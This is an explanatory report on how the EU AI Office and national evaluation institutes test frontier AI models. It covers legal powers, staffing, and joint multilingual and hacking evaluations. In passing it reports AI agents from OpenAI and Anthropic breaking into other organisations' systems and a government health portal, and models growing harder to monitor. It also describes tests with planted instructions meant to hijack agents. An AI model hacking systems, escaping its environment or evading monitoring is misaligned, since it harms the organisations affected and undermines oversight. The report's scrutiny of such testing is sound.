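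Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A company may therefore have another year to bring an older model into compliance while its newer one is already fully subject to the rules. Article 55 also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, which matters for the Chinese models that AISI and CAISI have tested. Enforcement would be harder for open-weight models, though, because an order to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

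### How the Code of Practice handles evaluation

Article 55 states the duty to evaluate in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, and covers everything from first identifying a model's risks to monitoring it after release. Providers must, for example, justify their criteria for acceptable risk. Several of the chapter's measures deal with models that act autonomously or use tools.

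The Code also provides for external evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that providers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. But the Code asks only for "appropriate" access for these evaluators and doesn't define the term, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper adds that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. A developer could give an evaluator a few days with the public version of a model and argue that this was appropriate, whereas AISI asks for a version that has not learned to refuse.

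Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the mandatory duties behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

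### Who defines a good evaluation

Critics often object that the Office enforces rules whose key terms developers define themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code specifies which steps require disclosure but lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Decisions about values can then look like technical findings.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. In some tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for a model that behaved the same way. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway because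 it considered the model's alignment the main safeguard. Better measurement would not settle whether that risk was acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish its own list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and require each developer to explain its decisions against that list. The Office could then compare companies and see which ones consistently differ from the rest. This seems useful and fairly cheap, but it would not show whether the test results themselves are correct. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, addresses that problem. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

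The criticism applies more to the Code than to the Act, because the Act lets the Office run its own tests and use its own standards. The Commission's research arm has published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could help it do so, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. Until the Office does its own testing, it has to judge most models by evidence that their developers selected.

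### Dialogue first

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. The Office held such talks for a year before it could use those powers, and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026.

This approach helps a small regulator because engineers can explain a new test more easily in a meeting than in a legal submission, and a company may fix a problem sooner if it isn't preparing a defence. But dialogue depends on what the company knows and is willing to say. Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

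If talks fail, the Commission has four formal powers.

| Article | Power | Grounds | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Checking compliance | Requests to more than 30 companies; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, up to a recall | Non-compliance or serious systemic risk | None |
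| 101 | Impose a fine | Breach of the rules, misleading answers or refused access | None |

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

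### The Office's own evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 does not require a provider to wait for the Office's results before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system either.

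The European Commission can demand much more access than AISI usually gets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission ask for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. With the weights, testers could remove a model's safeguards or train it further, which AISI often cannot do.

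The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This keeps the provider from training its next model on the test questions.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or take them directly from the Scientific Panel. Providers can object to an expert. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the provider or one of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. These rules are more exact than those of the White House Accord, which does not define an independent auditor. They may also be hard to meet, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working for the developers. Christoph describes the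 pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

### Corrective measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end a case without a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour. A binding commitment would be much stronger than the voluntary improvements that follow an AISI or CAISSI test, because the Commission could reopen the case if the company broke the commitment.

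The July regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can take this interim measure if it finds initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier drew attention in September to the powers of withdrawal and recall. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely.

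Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, even if the model itself complies.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so cases do not depend on a national regulator's resources, whereas data-protection cases often do.

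### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq, a legal news site, dates them to 29 August. That is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them.

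The requests came in two sets. The first, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It covered the use of external evaluators, how providers monitor models after release, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second, on copyright and transparency, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission has not named the recipients, and accounts differ on whether "more than 30 companies" covers both sets or only the second. Some of the companies were Chinese.

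OpenAI and Anthropic became the main test of the new powers because agents running on their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, the Office used its formal powers when dialogue was not enough, as it had said it would.

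Virkkunen said in Lisbon that on 6 November the Office had sent both companies further questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Office received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

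Formal proceedings may follow soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

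Even if the Commission opens proceedings, a fine could take a long time. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also faces political pressure not to decide quickly, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

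### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. The argument has some basis, since at least one of the OpenAI models involved in the July break-in was unreleased.

The opposing argument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This argument fits the purpose of the Act better, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not its model is on sale.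 The argument may be easier to defend for a model that was already on the market.

Neither the Commission nor a court had settled by early December whether the exemption covers testing. If it does, the Office could still demand evidence about released models but would have little power over the most capable models while they remain inside the companies that developed them.

### Staff and outside help

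A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Office also has other duties, so not all of its staff are available to supervise frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had called for firm enforcement, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and argued that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

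The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the compliance and safety teams, those two teams would have 110 staff in total. Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on subjects including model testing. But the Office's staff still have to decide what contractors should test and whether the results justify action against a company with far more engineers and lawyers than the Office has.

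The EU's legal powers have not yet given it earlier access to models than Britain gets by agreement. Britain's AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos before its release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) highlighted the delay. Most of that wait came before the Commission could compel access, so it is weak evidence of how quickly Article 92 would work. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier developers.

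## How do other national evaluation bodies compare with the UK and US institutes?

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, but the bodies that other governments have set up since 2023 cannot. The bodies in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India, France and China test models, fund research, write guidance or coordinate other agencies. There is no published example of any of them testing a frontier model before its release, which AISI and CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) do regularly.

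Most other national evaluation bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten participants: the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. India and China are outside the network. Australia's institute is the newest and began work in 2026.

A dash in the table means that there is no confirmed public figure.

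| Country | Legal basis | Host | Budget | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Main published work | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | No statute of its own | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £240m, plus £120m in the 2026 Budget | About 200 evaluators | Yes, by agreement | Tests of named models; Inspect | None |
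| US (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No statute of its own | NIST | Up to $10m for 2026, plus a loan | 34 evaluators | Yes, by agreement | Tests of Chinese models | None |
| Australia | No statute of its own | Industry department | A$29.8m over four years | Four teams | No published case | Joint tests; research on groups of agents | None; a separate regulator is planned |
| Canada | Government programme | Industry department | C$50m over five years | — | No published case | Research projects | None |
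| China (CnAISDA) | Association of institutions | No single host | — | — | No published case | Work by its members | None |
| France (INESIA) | Government decision | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | — | Drawn from member bodies | No published case | Joint tests | None |
| India | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Electronics and IT ministry | — | Spread over partner institutions | No published case | Research projects | None |
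| Japan | Government decision | IPA, a public technology agency | — | About 30 in late 2025, due to double | No published case | Guides | None |
| Singapore | Designation of an existing centre | Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the host centre | — | No published case | Joint tests | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | ETRI, a public research institute | — | 6 technical evaluators | None | One test of a named model; a list of 42 others | None |

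### Money and staff

Budget comparisons easily mislead because some governments announce annual sums and others announce totals for several years. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports figures from an Australian Senate hearing that put the UK institute's budget at A$120 million a year. Australia's institute has about A$30 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, so the UK institute gets about 16 times as much. In its first financial year, the Australian institute had only A$3.5 million. Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year.

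Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) reports 200 evaluation staff in Britain, 34 in the United States and six in South Korea. The South Korean figure covers only the institute's technical evaluators, so its total staff is larger. Japan's figure of 30 covers all staff, so comparing it with South Korea's six doesn't show that Japan has five times as many evaluators.

South Korea's science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. It plans to spend more than 6 trillion won, or 224 times as much, on AI performance and infrastructure. The country's institute can receive only part of the safety and trust budget.

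### Four types of body

National evaluation bodies fall roughly into four types. Testing laboratories, such as AISI and CAISI, run models and measure what they do, and South Korea's institute is the clearest other example. Coordinators, as in France and China, bring together agencies that already have the expertise. Research funders, such as Canada's institute, pay universities and other laboratories. Guidance writers tell companies how to test their own systems, which has been the main work of Japan's institute.

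Most bodies have more than one of these roles. Japan's institute also coordinates ministries, and Australia's both tests models and advises regulators. A body's type still matters when a dangerous model appears, because only a laboratory with staff, computing power and access to the model can test it within days. A body that funds research could take months to choose a team, and one that writes guidance would have to rely on the developer's results.

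### South Korea

South Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis of the group. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, directed the science minister to establish or designate a safety institute. The institute had already opened that November, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The law took effect in January 2026 and gives the institute a basis for safety and trust assessments, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The institute has not become a regulator, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, had promised at the launch that it would not be one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*.

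Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 domestic and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the subjects of the tests, but no scores. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the industry suspects the institute withheld the scores because they would have exposed the gap between foreign models and those that the government is paying Korean companies to build. If so, the institute has a conflict of interest that evaluators in countries without government-funded models would not have.

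The exception is Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao that handles both images and text. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) summarises the official results of December 2025, in which Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The test is the institute's most distinctive output, because few governments publish safety scores for a domestic company's product. But Kanana is not a frontier model, and outscoring two models from mid-2024 is a low standard.

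In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed report, written with Singapore's institute, on data leaks by AI agents. The report names the models only as A, B and C. Kim said the institute would in future publish as much as it could unless the company concerned refused. This gives developers a veto over publication, though AISI and CAISI also share many of their results only with developers.

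Other publications have less to do with testing. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) presents a quarterly forecast that measures how often and how closely keywords appear together in news reports. It found that "regulation" had become the most central term in coverage of AI safety. The forecast may help officials follow the debate, but it contains no evidence about what models can do. It is a surprising use of time for an institute with only six technical evaluators.

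South Korea has not gained access to models before their release. The science ministry confirmed in August 2026 that all 42 tests took place after release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), and the country has no legal or institutional channel for getting a model earlier. By then the ministry or the institute had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on shared methods, Korean-language tests and red-teaming of agents, but an agreement with a developer does not by itself bring early access.

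Korean officials obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June, but for use rather than evaluation. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* reported that access went to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which was to use the model to find and fix software flaws. The agency gained access as one of about 150 organisations, along with companies such as Samsung Electronics.

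*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends amending Article 12 of the AI Basic Act so that South Korea's institute can test systems in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. The amendment would help most with publication, because the institute already tests released models but lets companies decide how much the public learns.

### Australia

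Australia's institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), from internal briefings the department released under freedom-of-information law, describes plans for four teams. One looks for emerging risks, one tests advanced systems, one advises agencies and regulators, and one tracks what those regulators do about the risks. Officials wrote that the institute "has no statutory powers" and would not offer advice to the public.

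The Australian branch is supposed to record whether the responsible agency acted on a reported problem, whereas AISI and CAISI publish little about what happens after they report one. The record would be valuable if the government published it.

The Australian officials aimed to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. In July the assistant minister for science, Andrew Charlton, told a conference that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners and had started in its first month. He did not name a model, give a result or say whether any test took place before release (*AI Safety Forum*). The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency, among the partners, and mentions memorandums with frontier developers. The claim of testing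 is credible, but outsiders do not yet have a published evaluation to assess.

The institute's most distinctive work concerns groups of AI agents. With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, it studied how a malicious instruction or a mistake can spread from one agent to others. Charlton compared this to traffic, where a jam can form even when every driver follows the rules. According to a statement on the Attorney-General's Department website, the project is finalised. Tests of a single model would miss this problem, and a small institute can study it with models that anyone can buy.

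The Australian institute's position could soon change more than that of any other body in the table. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal, the Australian government announced plans for mandatory safety duties and a new regulator. Frontier companies would have to let the institute independently evaluate their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator could penalise companies that refused. Testing and enforcement would then be the work of separate bodies in Australia, whereas the European Commission does both.

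For now this is only an intention. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which models qualify. Australia has also changed course before. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* reports that the government dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails after two and a half years of consultation, and scrapped an expert advisory body it had spent 15 months setting up.

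### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024, earlier than any other country in this group. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology organisations take part. The secretariat sits in the IPA, which is called the Innovation Platform Agency in the institute's July 2026 overview and the Information-technology Promotion Agency in the OECD's entry from the same month, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026). A council under the Cabinet Office sets government policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, oversees projects.

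The institute is most distinctive for its practical guides. One explains what developers and providers should look for when they evaluate a system, another how to organise red-teaming, and others how to manage data quality or set up the job of chief AI officer. The institute has also published an approach to AI incidents. Working groups, made up mainly of private companies, apply this guidance to healthcare and robotics and report what businesses need. The institute reasons that experts in a field can win public acceptance for AI more easily than a general authority can. A hospital gets more practical help from such a guide than from a frontier model's score on hacking tasks, but it can't use the guide to determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

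Japan's government now wants more testing. The AI Basic Plan of December 2025 calls for the country's AI Safety Institute to be drastically strengthened, with the size of Britain's AISI as the benchmark, and orders its staff to be doubled immediately. According to a presentation by the Japanese institute, it would evaluate models, and the government would consider its findings when investigating AI risks under Article 16 of Japan's AI law. The institute would still have no power over developers.

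Even after doubling its staff, Japan's institute will be much smaller than the British one it uses as a benchmark. It had roughly 30 staff before the increase, according to The Legal Wire, so it would have about 60, compared with some 200 evaluators in Britain. Japan's Cabinet Office has described the institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes.

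Under a Cabinet Office spending plan, IPA would use some of the money to pay private companies to develop guides and testing tools for AI agents, and benchmarks on subjects including jailbreaks, security and robotics. The Cabinet Office also wants to study a scheme for certifying that AI systems are safe. This is more ambitious than the work of AISI, which considers the science too young for certification.

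### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore designated the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. The centre already had S$50 million in public funding for research on trustworthy technology.

Singapore's best-known contribution is Moonshot, an open-source toolkit companies can use to run benchmarks and red-team their applications. The government-backed AI Verify Foundation released it, rather than the country's institute. Unlike AISI's Inspect, Moonshot is meant largely for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Both tools have been used in tests by several countries, according to a presentation by the Korea AI Safety Institute. Singapore's institute has also led a multilingual test of safety rules with Japan and Britain.

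Singapore has more influence on testing than its size would suggest, because it helps decide what others measure when they adopt its testing tool. It can have this influence even without early access to frontier models.

### France and China

France launched its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with a directorate of the economy ministry. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The design avoids the cost of a new agency, but the members keep their own budgets and priorities.

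INESIA's most visible output so far is its participation in international tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists France among the participants in the multilingual exercise. France is the only country in this group with a general-purpose AI developer, Mistral AI, that the EU AI Office directly supervises, so INESIA can contribute expertise without enforcement powers of its own.

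China presented its AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It links institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its main role at launch was to represent China in international discussions on AI safety, where foreign governments had lacked an obvious Chinese counterpart.

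The technical work comes from the members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested recent models against it in areas such as hacking, biology, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model fell in the red zone. These are real tests of frontier models, but the laboratory also develops its own models, which makes it less independent than a government evaluator.

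### Canada and India

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside its industry department, but other organisations do much of the work. CIFAR, a research organisation that had already run much of Canada's AI strategy, funds and directs academic projects, while the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities. The academic projects set the institute apart. Funding academic research suits a country with many leading AI researchers and few frontier developers, and it can produce methods that testers elsewhere use. However, it leaves the Canadian government less able to examine a new model at short notice.

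India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The institute follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre works through universities and other partners. The mission has supported projects to detect deepfakes and measure bias, both of which are more everyday harms in India than autonomous hacking. There is no public record of the institute testing a frontier model.

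### Who has tested a frontier model

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI have tested frontier models and published scores. South Korea's institute has tested leading foreign models after their release, including for offensive cyber skills, but has not published scores for them by name. Australian ministers say their institute has begun such tests. Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have taken part in shared exercises, but none of the four has published a test of a frontier model that it carried out alone. China's association leaves testing to its members.

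In a more flattering comparison, South Korea's science ministry told Money Today that publishing results for commercial models was rare, that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never done so. The claim about Britain is wrong, because AISI had published results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other models by August 2026. This error makes the ministry a weak source on the other countries, although no such results from them are known.

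### What a small centre can do

The best argument for a national centre in a country without frontier developers is that it can test models in the country's own language. Models can behave differently in different languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English. British and American testers have little reason to check Korean or Japanese thoroughly. South Korea's institute has built its own Korean-language test data and plans to use it with OpenAI to look for invented facts and unsafe answers. This testing doesn't require access to unreleased models, and a developer may welcome the help.

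Another benefit is expertise inside government. A health or consumer regulator dealing with a failing AI system needs someone to explain what went wrong, and a foreign institute may be busy or unable to share what it knows. Australia's plan for a regulator makes this need more pressing, because an agency that can demand an evaluation needs someone competent to do it or check a contractor's work.

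Dependence on other countries strengthens the argument, but it also shows the limits of testing. American export controls cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models in June 2026, the Australian Academy of Science complained in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. The academy concluded that Australia needs "sovereign AI capability", meaning computing power, research funding and models for local problems such as bushfires. A testing institute would not have restored access. At most, it could have told the government which tasks depended on the missing models and which alternatives were safe.

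Procurement should be the most practical use for the smaller institutes, since governments buy AI for tax offices and hospitals whatever they think of frontier risks. A central team could test a product once so that dozens of agencies don't each have to. Australia's institute has a mandate to support better decisions on deployment, and Japan's guides could help buyers question suppliers. However, there is no published case of a smaller institute changing what a government bought.

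### The problem of duplication

The opposing argument is that small institutes repeat tests that larger ones have done better. AISI has about 200 evaluators and often tests models before release, with their safety filters off. Six people in South Korea who test the same model after release, through the commercial service, are unlikely to find a dangerous ability that AISI missed. Their tests also come after the developer has decided to release the model.

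Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, argues in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that AISI got early access to models such as Mythos because it was well funded, and that Australia should therefore spend more. Her argument is partly convincing, because developers have little reason to give an unreleased model to a team that can't tell them anything new. But five developers let CAISI test their models before release, even though its budget is a fraction of AISI's. CAISI has the advantage of belonging to the developers' home government. Britain's access was interrupted in September despite its spending. More money would probably make Australia's institute more useful to developers, but it wouldn't guarantee that they or the US government would allow it access.

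Duplication is also hard to avoid when institutes keep their results private. South Korea has listed the 42 models it tested but not the results, so other governments cannot rely on the work and may repeat it. Publishing the scores would reduce this waste with almost no extra effort.

Small institutes have a much stronger case for testing AI in local languages, testing the systems used in their countries' hospitals and public services, and studying neglected questions such as how groups of agents fail than for copying AISI's tests of hacking or biological skills without AISI's access. Australia's A$7.5 million a year could pay for a few such projects but not for a second AISI, and IDM considers it too little even for the range of tasks the government has already given Australia's institute.

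## Can governments rely on each other's tests?

Australia or South Korea could leave tests of models' hacking and biological skills to AISI and CAISSI and use the results. They would need to know how the testers arrived at each score, and the testers would need to keep their access to the models. Institutes have made progress on comparing their methods since 2024, but testers' access to models is less certain, as Britain discovered in September 2026.

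### The international network

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It still has the same ten members. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce them.

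In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlights the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

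The new name reflects a narrower purpose. The members now focus more on how to measure what AI can do and less on what governments should do about it. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, since it distrusts safety regulation but wants good measurement. NIST announced the network's next publication on its website in February 2026.

### What the joint tests found

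The members have run joint tests mainly to learn how much results depend on method. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents and was the network's largest up to then. Every member except the United States is listed among the participants, and the testers used an American version of one set of hacking tasks.

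Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were harmful requests, some contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, and some were innocent requests that were easy to handle unsafely. An agent passed if it behaved safely, for instance by refusing to commit fraud or by asking which of two people with the same name should get an email. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open model, passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%.

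The differences between languages are weak evidence because the testers ran each language only once, and a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some of the translated tools also failed. When the user was innocent, Model B in particular did better in Farsi than in English, even if an attacker had planted an instruction. The Canadian testers attributed this to incompetence rather than caution, because the models often could not carry out the attacker's instructions in Farsi. They expected safety in Farsi to decline as the models became more capable.

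Grading was another source of error. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then checked the grades. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Two institutes that ran the same test with different judges could therefore publish quite different scores.

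In the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 hard tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The testers began with common settings and then changed them one at a time.

| Change in set-up | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E averaged 10.5% instead of 67.5%, and Model F 8.2% instead of 56.5% |
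| Higher temperature (more random choice of words), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F changed little |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect overall, though one prompt cut Model F's Intercode score to 50.8% |
| One of the main programming tools removed | No significant effect overall; the agents found workarounds but used far more tokens |
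| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |

Most of these changes mattered less than the testers had expected, which is encouraging for anyone comparing results. But the models were weak by today's standards, and AISI has since found that larger token limits raise newer models' scores considerably, so the last row is a poor guide to current tests.

Institutes that share a test also share its faults, so they may agree on a wrong score. One Intercode task named a file that did not exist, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

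Singapore and South Korea tried a stricter check in their joint study of data leaks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The two institutes agreed on 12 everyday tasks, such as handling refunds and welcoming new staff, but built their test environments separately. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. The testers also counted how often an agent failed before it could have leaked anything, because such failures can make an agent look safe. The same count would have made the Farsi results easier to interpret.

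### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
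- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
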